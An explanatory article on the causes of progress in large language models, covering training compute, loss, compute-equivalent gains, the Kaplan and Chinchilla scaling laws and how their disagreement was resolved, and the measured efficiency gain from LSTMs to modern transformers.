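# Scale, architecture and data as causes of progress in large language models

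## What scale, architecture and data mean, and what each side claims

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which have improved quickly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki recalls that GPT-2, from 2019, was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently; the company's models of 2026 resolve open problems in mathematics. Over those years developers made the models larger, trained them on more text and used far more computing power on each one. They also changed the design of the networks (the architecture), chose the training text with more care and added new stages of training. How much each change contributed is disputed. The answer matters in practice because only a rich laboratory can buy much more computing power, whereas a better dataset or design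 can spread to poorer rivals.

### How developers train a model

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next in the text would have been slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

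A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. Post-training makes it usable, and commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil-language model, describes this step as further training on example conversations, ignoring prediction errors on the user's side of each exchange. The model therefore practices writing only the answers. Many developers then train it on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems.

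In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers pretrained two small models, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents. Neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question until post-training, which used about 0.2% as much computing as pretraining, taught them the format. Both still lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, scoring around 25% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, which is what guessing would give. Pachocki similarly says that in large models, pretraining creates latent capabilities and later techniques draw them out, though he grants that newer methods blur the line between the stages.

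### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and "model size" means their count, N. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Many current models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as many sub-networks ("experts") and a gate that sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are the active parameters, and they can be a small fraction of the total. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

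The number of training tokens, D, measures the amount of data. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many, another 4N. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, because only they are used for a given token.

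The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* reports that Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all one trillion parameters instead would overstate the compute by a factor of about 31.

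Scale covers parameters, tokens and compute, and one model can be larger than another on one of these measures but smaller on another. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3.3 billion active parameters and trained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). That is more than twice as many tokens as Kimi K2, but the formula gives only 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP of compute, about a quarter of Kimi K2's.

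### Loss and benchmarks

Progress has two common yardsticks. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text that developers held out of training. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; with a probability of one tenth, the loss would be 2.30. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss (2 and 10 here). A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because no reader could predict every word of a text with certainty. Two models' losses are comparable only if both were tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

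A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are closer than loss to what users want, but benchmark scores and loss don't always change together. OpenAI notes that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do without changing its loss.

### Putting improvements into one currency

Suppose a new architecture adds ten points on some benchmark. To compare that with a larger training run, researchers need a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain, for improvements that developers add after the initial training. Others now apply it to pretraining methods as well. The procedure goes as follows:

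1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the improvement, at the same compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

In an invented example, the old method scores 60% after 10²⁴ FLOP of training and the new one scores 70% after the same amount. If the old method would have needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 70%, the gain is 5. Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the compute used, so the new model has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developers also use ten times as much training compute, effective compute rises to 50 times the original 10²⁴ FLOP, with a factor of 10 from the extra compute and a factor of 5 from the better method.

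An earlier version of this idea comes from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown calculated that, seven years after the image classifier AlexNet, researchers could match it with 44 times less compute. The figure depends on the baseline, and would have been 30 if AlexNet's makers had stopped training after 62 passes through their images. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask for a baseline that wastes no compute.

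The compute-equivalent gain also depends on the test used to measure it, so a figure means little unless the test is named. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions through post-training, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 on following instructions but found none on many other language benchmarks.

The gain can also depend on scale. The invented example assumed that the factor of 5 would hold with a budget ten times larger, but it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute. It compares the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which processes tokens strictly one after another. The transformer's advantage in that comparison, as reported by the research group Epoch AI, was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The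 benefit of a scale-dependent improvement like this is hard to credit to design alone, since most of it appears only when developers also use more compute.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that scale explains progress may mean any of these:

- More scale reliably lowers loss.
- Most past progress came from more scale.
- More scale will be enough for the progress still to come.

The claim about loss has the best support. Loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls this one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. The next section covers the fitted formulas. But Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, points out in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that clear laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of text, while the industry has extended the word "scaling" to cover data quality,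 post-training and longer reasoning. He adds that scaling works only if the training objective, the data, the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the computing infrastructure all keep working as the model grows.

The claim about the past needs historical evidence, which scaling laws cannot supply. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, but that growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement. This supports the claim for pretraining in those years. The study does not cover post-training, and it measured progress by loss on a few standard collections of text.

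The claim that scale will be enough for future progress is a forecast. It depends on chips and useful text remaining available, and on further drops in loss bringing the abilities people want. Millidge doubts the second condition for ordinary web text, because difficult mathematics is so rare there that a model can get much better at predicting the web while getting only slightly better at novel problems.

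Loss could have fallen predictably with scale throughout a decade in which better data caused most of the progress. Scale could also have caused most of the progress so far, and developers could still run short of text for further scaling next year. Similarly, more fertiliser reliably raises a field's yield, but this doesn't show that fertiliser, rather than better seed, caused most of the last century's gains, still less that fertiliser alone will be enough for the next century.

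### The positions

In *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Cameron Wolfe credits scale with most of the recent advances and quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that with a large dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed". Pachocki's current view is milder. He ties new capabilities to falling loss, but credits the recent fall in loss at OpenAI to long-term research as well as compute.

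In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that much of what forecasters count as better algorithms is really better training text, though he admits he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since published a small-scale test, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, in which improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a 12-fold compute-equivalent gain and improvements in model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. These results rank data above architecture, but they don't show how either compares with scale because the test used a fixed compute budget.

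Others argue that architecture matters mainly because it makes scale usable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the main quantitative case for this view, tracing most of the measured efficiency gain to two changes whose benefit grows with compute. Patel also argues that without better designs, large training runs would break down or become too slow to be practical.

The last position is that progress will need new methods. Millidge leans this way too. He reasons that if laboratories must pay experts to write out examples of every skill, the models "still lack the critical core of learning". In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel likewise sees little clear progress in how much a model learns from each example.

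Millidge and Patel appear under several of these positions without contradicting themselves, because one can believe that data drove past progress, that architecture allowed scaling to work, and that neither will be enough in future. A later section covers the general arguments about whether more compute must outperform other approaches.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

When a laboratory releases a new model, it has usually changed the size, the data and the architecture at once. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and the small gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU. Greater training compute therefore can't explain the improvement. Five years of changes in data, architecture and post-training could, but the comparison doesn't show which of these were responsible.

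Millidge tries to isolate the cause by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, whose architectures he calls practically identical. Qwen3 is vastly stronger, so he credits the data. But its dataset was larger as well as better suited to the tests, and a larger dataset is also an increase in scale. Architecture and scale overlap too, because switching to mixture-of-experts can multiply the parameter count while compute per token stays the same. The newest model also doesn't always use the most training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model.

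Researchers usually lack the comparison that would settle the matter. A model the size of GPT-4, trained on text of the quality that GPT-3 had, would show the effect of size alone, but Millidge observes that nobody released such a model and probably nobody trained one. Such experiments are possible on small models. *It's All Training* compares the two weak models with a third that had the same architecture and training budget but learned from a synthetic corpus, meaning text generated by other models. The third model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had received their extra post-training. Since the architecture and budget were the same, the data must have made the difference. But training and running the models that generated the corpus also took compute, which the usual accounting leaves out, so some of the apparent gain from data came from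 that compute.

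## How prediction error falls as models, data and compute grow

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs, most of them small, and then use to predict the loss of a larger one. The formulas for language models are power laws, which means that each time compute grows by a given factor, the loss shrinks by the same percentage. If a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Weng notes that this relation is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so people are tempted to extend it to amounts of compute that nobody has yet used.

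Besides predicting the loss, a scaling law can help developers decide whether to use a fixed compute budget to train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Two studies reached different conclusions about this choice, and their disagreement shaped the models of the early 2020s.

### The advice of 2020: grow the model first

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When neither of the other two quantities was holding the model back, loss followed a power law in each:

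L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%. When compute was divided in the best way, its exponent was 0.050, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times more text. The exponent relating loss to data is larger than the one for model size, which seems to favour adding text instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the apparent contradiction by sample efficiency, since a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. On this view, a developer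 should train a very large model and stop well before it has finished improving.

Developers followed the advice, tripling model size without increasing the amount of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly fewer.

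The formulas also implied that loss could not keep falling as C^−0.05. If data grows as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, it eventually becomes the bottleneck, and loss can then fall only as C^−0.03. They calculated that the two predictions would intersect at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and that their laws must break down by that point. Gopher's budget, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, was already within that range.

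### The advice of 2022: grow both equally

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of a budget in three ways:

1. They trained models of many sizes for four different lengths each, and picked out the run with the lowest loss at every level of compute.
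2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text, so loss plotted against size forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the third. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. The well-known rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the first method, which gave about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one with 67 billion.

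The formula in the third method has become the standard way to write a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of scale removes. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens for a limited number of steps. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

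These exponents are not directly comparable with the much smaller ones from 2020. The 2022 exponents describe only how the part of the loss above E falls, whereas the 2020 formulas have no floor, so their exponents describe the fall of the whole loss, including the part that cannot shrink.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on nearly five times as many tokens. Putting both models into the formula gives these losses (the terms are rounded separately):

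| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited parameters, A/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher's shortage of data adds almost five times as much to its predicted loss as its shortage of parameters. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.031 to the loss, but its extra training text removes 0.088. Chinchilla uses slightly more compute by this approximation. Training it on 1.2 trillion tokens would make its compute equal to Gopher's, and its predicted loss would be 1.944, still clearly lower than Gopher's.

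The same reasoning gives the best split for any budget. At fixed compute, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The gain from the parameters matches the loss from the missing tokens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Gopher the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so a small percentage increase in data would have reduced prediction error about four times as much as the same percentage increase in parameters. Solving the equation together with C = 6ND gives a best N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The exponent is near one half because α and β are similar.

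By these constants, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would still have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. That margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the constants, so it is not reliable, but the estimate suggests that the large models of 2021 were trained on far too little text for their size.

As predicted, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the exam's 57 subjects. Some of this advantage may come from other changes, since Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. In a side experiment on a model of 680 million parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the new optimiser setup lowered loss by itself. A later section estimates how much compute the move to Chinchilla's proportions saved.

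### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. The 2020 study lowered it on the same long schedule in every run, so a model stopped early never reached the low learning rates that would have improved it.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by repeating the older study and correcting its settings step by step. They used models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. On one of them, RefinedWeb, the results were as follows:

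| Settings | Exponent of best model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first row is above 0.73 because the published 0.73 included a correction for batch size. Without that correction, the figure from 2020 was 0.88.

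The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates the compute of the larger models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. This error made the best model size seem to start low and rise steeply as compute grew.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. In the 2020 experiments, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the ideal training run for some of the small ones. Those models needed extra text to get past warmup, which inflated the optimal number of tokens at small compute budgets and made that number appear to grow more slowly as budgets increased.

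Batch size is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. The 2020 experiments used a fixed batch size of about half a million tokens, so the small models were adjusted only a few hundred times. Learning-rate decay, the suspected cause of the difference between the 2020 and Chinchilla results, changed the exponent by just 0.03, and Porian and colleagues matched the Chinchilla result without it.

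*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), by Pearce and Song, uses a simulation to show the same counting problem. The 2020 study left out embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token to the network. Under the simulation's constants, this table makes up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song took a formula fitted to Chinchilla's runs, generated losses for 20 models across the older study's range of sizes, and left the embeddings out of the count. The exponent came out close to 0.73. The same law can therefore produce both pieces of advice, depending on which parameters researchers count and how small their models are.

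DeepMind's 2022 advice has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main Chinchilla results hold when parameters are counted differently. Porian and colleagues report that the errors they found shrink at larger scale, though their runs were much smaller than DeepMind's.

The third method is the weak part of the 2022 paper. It gave an exponent with a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which is surprisingly narrow for about 400 runs. It also recommended 4.1 trillion tokens for a model of 67 billion parameters, where the first method recommended 1.5 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted the formula to a partial reconstruction of the original data. The published intervals turned out to be implausibly narrow, and the new fit brought the third method into line with the other two. Chinchilla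 still comes out ahead of Gopher, but the third decimal place of the losses above is unreliable.

### Why developers train small models for longer

Few developers now stop at 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Porian and colleagues note in their review of later work that including this cost shifts the best choice towards smaller models. Smaller models cost less to run and fit on smaller hardware.

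A model can be somewhat smaller than the best size without needing much more training compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 0.6 times the best size can reach the same loss with 20% more. If that is roughly right, and Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens are optimal, a model of 42 billion parameters trained on 2.8 trillion tokens would be about as good. Training it would take an extra 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but each token it processes in use would save 5.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, because running a model takes about two operations per parameter. The smaller model would use less compute in total after about 2.1 trillion tokens of use, which ten million people using 10,000 tokens a day would reach in three weeks.

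The more a developer expects people to use a model, the more sense it makes to train a smaller model on more data. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the previous section, trained on about 11,000 tokens per active parameter, or about 1,200 per parameter counting all of its experts. Beyond some point, however, making the model smaller becomes less and less worthwhile. Extra data reduces only the B/D^β term in the formula and leaves A/N^α unchanged, so a model that is too small can never reach the target loss, however long it trains.

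This practice means that a model's size no longer indicates how much compute was used to train it. A new model that beats an older one with more parameters may have used more training compute, because its developer trained it on many more tokens. Its smaller size alone doesn't show that better methods caused the improvement.

### Why loss might follow a power law

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws. Researchers have since proposed two main kinds of explanation, one based on the structure of the data and one on the geometry of the model.

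The data explanation is that the loss follows a power law because the frequencies of patterns in the data do. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* quotes the researchers' phrase for this, "power law in, power law out". Some words, facts and patterns are common, but most are rare. Suppose a model learns the most common patterns first and has room for only n of them. Its remaining error comes from the patterns it has left out. If the frequency of the i-th most common pattern falls as 1/i^(1+k), the total frequency of all patterns beyond the n-th falls roughly as 1/n^k, and so does the loss.

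*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that real language models represent the rare patterns too. A model represents each token internally as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. Only m directions in this m-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but a model has to represent far more than m tokens and concepts. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one concept slightly activates others.

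When many directions share a space of m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. If interference causes the error, doubling the model's width, m, should halve the error. Liu and colleagues built a toy model with adjustable overlap. With little overlap, the loss depended on how common the different features were, as the data explanation predicts. The loss fell as 1/m when overlap was strong, across a wide range of frequency patterns.

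In four families of open models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, all tokens had a representation, and the overlaps between representations shrank as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The theory predicts that error is also proportional to 1/m, which is an exponent of 1. The Decoder reports measured exponents of 0.91 for these models and 0.88 for Chinchilla's data. A transformer's parameter count, N, is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as m³, so an error proportional to 1/m is proportional to N^−0.33, close to the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.34.

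This is good but indirect evidence for superposition. The measurements on real models cover only the output layer's representations of tokens, and researchers could not vary the overlap in those models as they could in the toy model. A theory of width also doesn't explain why loss falls with more data. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* adds two mechanisms to explain what width does not. One part of the loss falls with depth because successive layers average out one another's errors. Another part comes from the training process and falls in inverse proportion to about the cube root of training time.

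How much of the improvement can be credited to data depends on which explanation is correct. If the data's structure sets the exponent, a differently composed dataset could make loss fall faster as models grow. If strong superposition sets it, changing the mix of text should hardly affect how fast loss falls with width, although it can still change the loss itself. The Decoder reports that the researchers expect little room for faster scaling on ordinary language, but some in specialised fields where a few concepts dominate. They also expect the power law in width to end once a model's width matches its vocabulary size, because every token could then have its own direction.

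### How a good fit can mislead

In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng discusses how tricky these laws are to fit in practice. Several studies show that a formula can fit existing runs well and still predict new ones badly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that lets the parameter and data terms interact. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss and the other formula explained 99.8%. But when the researchers extrapolated to larger models, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large as the other's. It was about six times as large when they fitted both formulas to a sparser set of runs and predicted far outside it.

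The choice of test runs matters as much as the choice of formula. If a laboratory trains every test model on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, parameters and tokens always rise together, and the laboratory cannot tell which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests this case. When fitted to runs with a single ratio, the Chinchilla formula explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and the 2020 formula explained 50%. Developers who train small models on thousands of tokens per parameter need this kind of prediction.

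The second Chinchilla method approximates the loss curve with a parabola. As Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* explains, the approximation is close only near the curve's lowest point. When α and β differ, one side of the curve is steeper than the other, so the fitted minimum can shift with the range of model sizes researchers include.

The largest training runs have the fewest comparisons. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at Gopher's scale, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than a straight line on logarithmic axes implies. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) adds that researchers calibrated the standard formula on plentiful text that models saw only once. Repeated text needs a different formula, which the section on data covers.

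### What has to stay the same

A scaling law describes models that share an architecture, a training recipe and a kind of training text. Porian and colleagues note that writing the loss as L(N, D), a function of the number of parameters N and training tokens D, doesn't show that many different models could have N parameters and that there are many ways to train them on D tokens. In practice, each point on the curve comes from one configuration of model and training.

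Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on loss. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM had a much larger effect. The LSTM predicted the first tokens of a passage equally well but did worse on later ones. Changing the training text alters E, because some text is harder to predict, but it may not change the best balance between model size and amount of data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on another web collection and on computer code, the best model size grew as C^0.50 for the web text and C^0.53 for the code, close to their original result.

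The training recipe can distort estimates of what scale contributes. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss of the smallest runs by up to 0.5, nearly nine times the predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The same changes made little difference in the largest runs. Comparing badly tuned small models with large ones would therefore overstate how much compute reduces loss, because part of the gap comes from poor tuning. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, helped more as compute increased.

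A scaling law fitted to one recipe can therefore be used to estimate how much compute that recipe would need to match a newer model, which is the third step in calculating a compute-equivalent gain. The law does not show why the newer model is better. If a laboratory changes its architecture and training text while also using ten times more compute, the old curve predicts only the improvement from the extra compute.

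## What architecture and training methods contribute

When a new model outperforms the scaling curve of older models, the gain comes from better methods, better training text or both. Methods are easier to test because researchers can change one part of a network or its training and keep the text and compute the same. Most such changes save less than half of the compute needed to reach the same performance. A few save far more, but the amount depends on how much compute the developer has.

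### From the LSTM to the transformer

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At each token, it drops part of that memory, adds something new and predicts what comes next. Because the memory at each token depends on the memory at the previous one, training has to go through a text in order, even on a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once.

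A transformer keeps representations of all earlier tokens and combines them through a mechanism called attention. For each token, it scores how relevant every earlier token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' representations. The whole text is already known during training, so the model can do this for all positions at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) points out that the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the text in older recurrent networks but stays fixed in a transformer. However, the number of comparisons between tokens in a transformer grows with the square of the text's length.

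The transformer can therefore use many chips efficiently in parallel during training, and it can look up any earlier token directly. A comparison at equal FLOP captures only the benefit of direct lookup, because parallel training shortens a run without reducing the arithmetic it requires. The compute-equivalent gains below leave out the benefit of parallel training, even though a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably take far too long to be worth starting without it.

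### Taking a modern transformer apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tries to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain previously estimated for 2012 to 2023. The researchers took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

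| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each part of a layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

Multiplying the gains measured for individual components overstates their combined effect. When the researchers reverted four components at once, they measured a 1.33-fold difference, while multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold one. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the gain measured jointly is 7.9-fold.

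The researchers suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Putting old parts into a modern car one at a time therefore makes each new part look more valuable than it was.

### A gain that grows with compute

Even after adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenisers, the researchers could explain only a 76-fold gain at this small scale. They then trained LSTMs and transformers ranging from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute (C) grew. The loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

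The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By the scaling exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Smaller changes had little effect on the exponent, so their advantage doesn't grow in this way. A transformer with the 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern transformer's, and the choice between SGD and AdamW also made little difference.

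The other scale-dependent improvement in the study is the move from the 2020 advice on model size to the Chinchilla proportions. The researchers estimated its effect by calculation, not experiment. Assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct, they calculated how much extra compute a developer would need if it followed the 2020 advice exactly. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 budget, the newer advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The reduction grows with the budget, but real developers may not have followed the old advice so closely. Putting Gopher's actual parameter and token counts into the formula suggests that a well-proportioned model could have reached the same loss with about a quarter of its compute.

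Extrapolated to the 2023 budget, the gains are:

| Change | Gain | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with 2020 proportions | 352× | 72% |
| 2020 proportions to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the progress. A developer who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from the same inventions.

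A scale-dependent improvement can also make progress appear to continue after developers stop inventing new methods. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but, by the study's estimate, would stay at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

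The largest transformer in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND formula, and the estimate is for a budget about 65,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents change it a great deal. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The total has also changed between versions of the paper. The ICML abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which discusses an earlier version, cites 21,400. The share from scale-dependent changes has been steadier, at close to 90% in the ICML abstract and 88% now. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the total, though the total is known only to within a factor of ten or so.

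The choice of LSTM also matters. The researchers used a plain single-layer LSTM, which did better than a two-layer one at every size, but they say more tuning might narrow the gap. They trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

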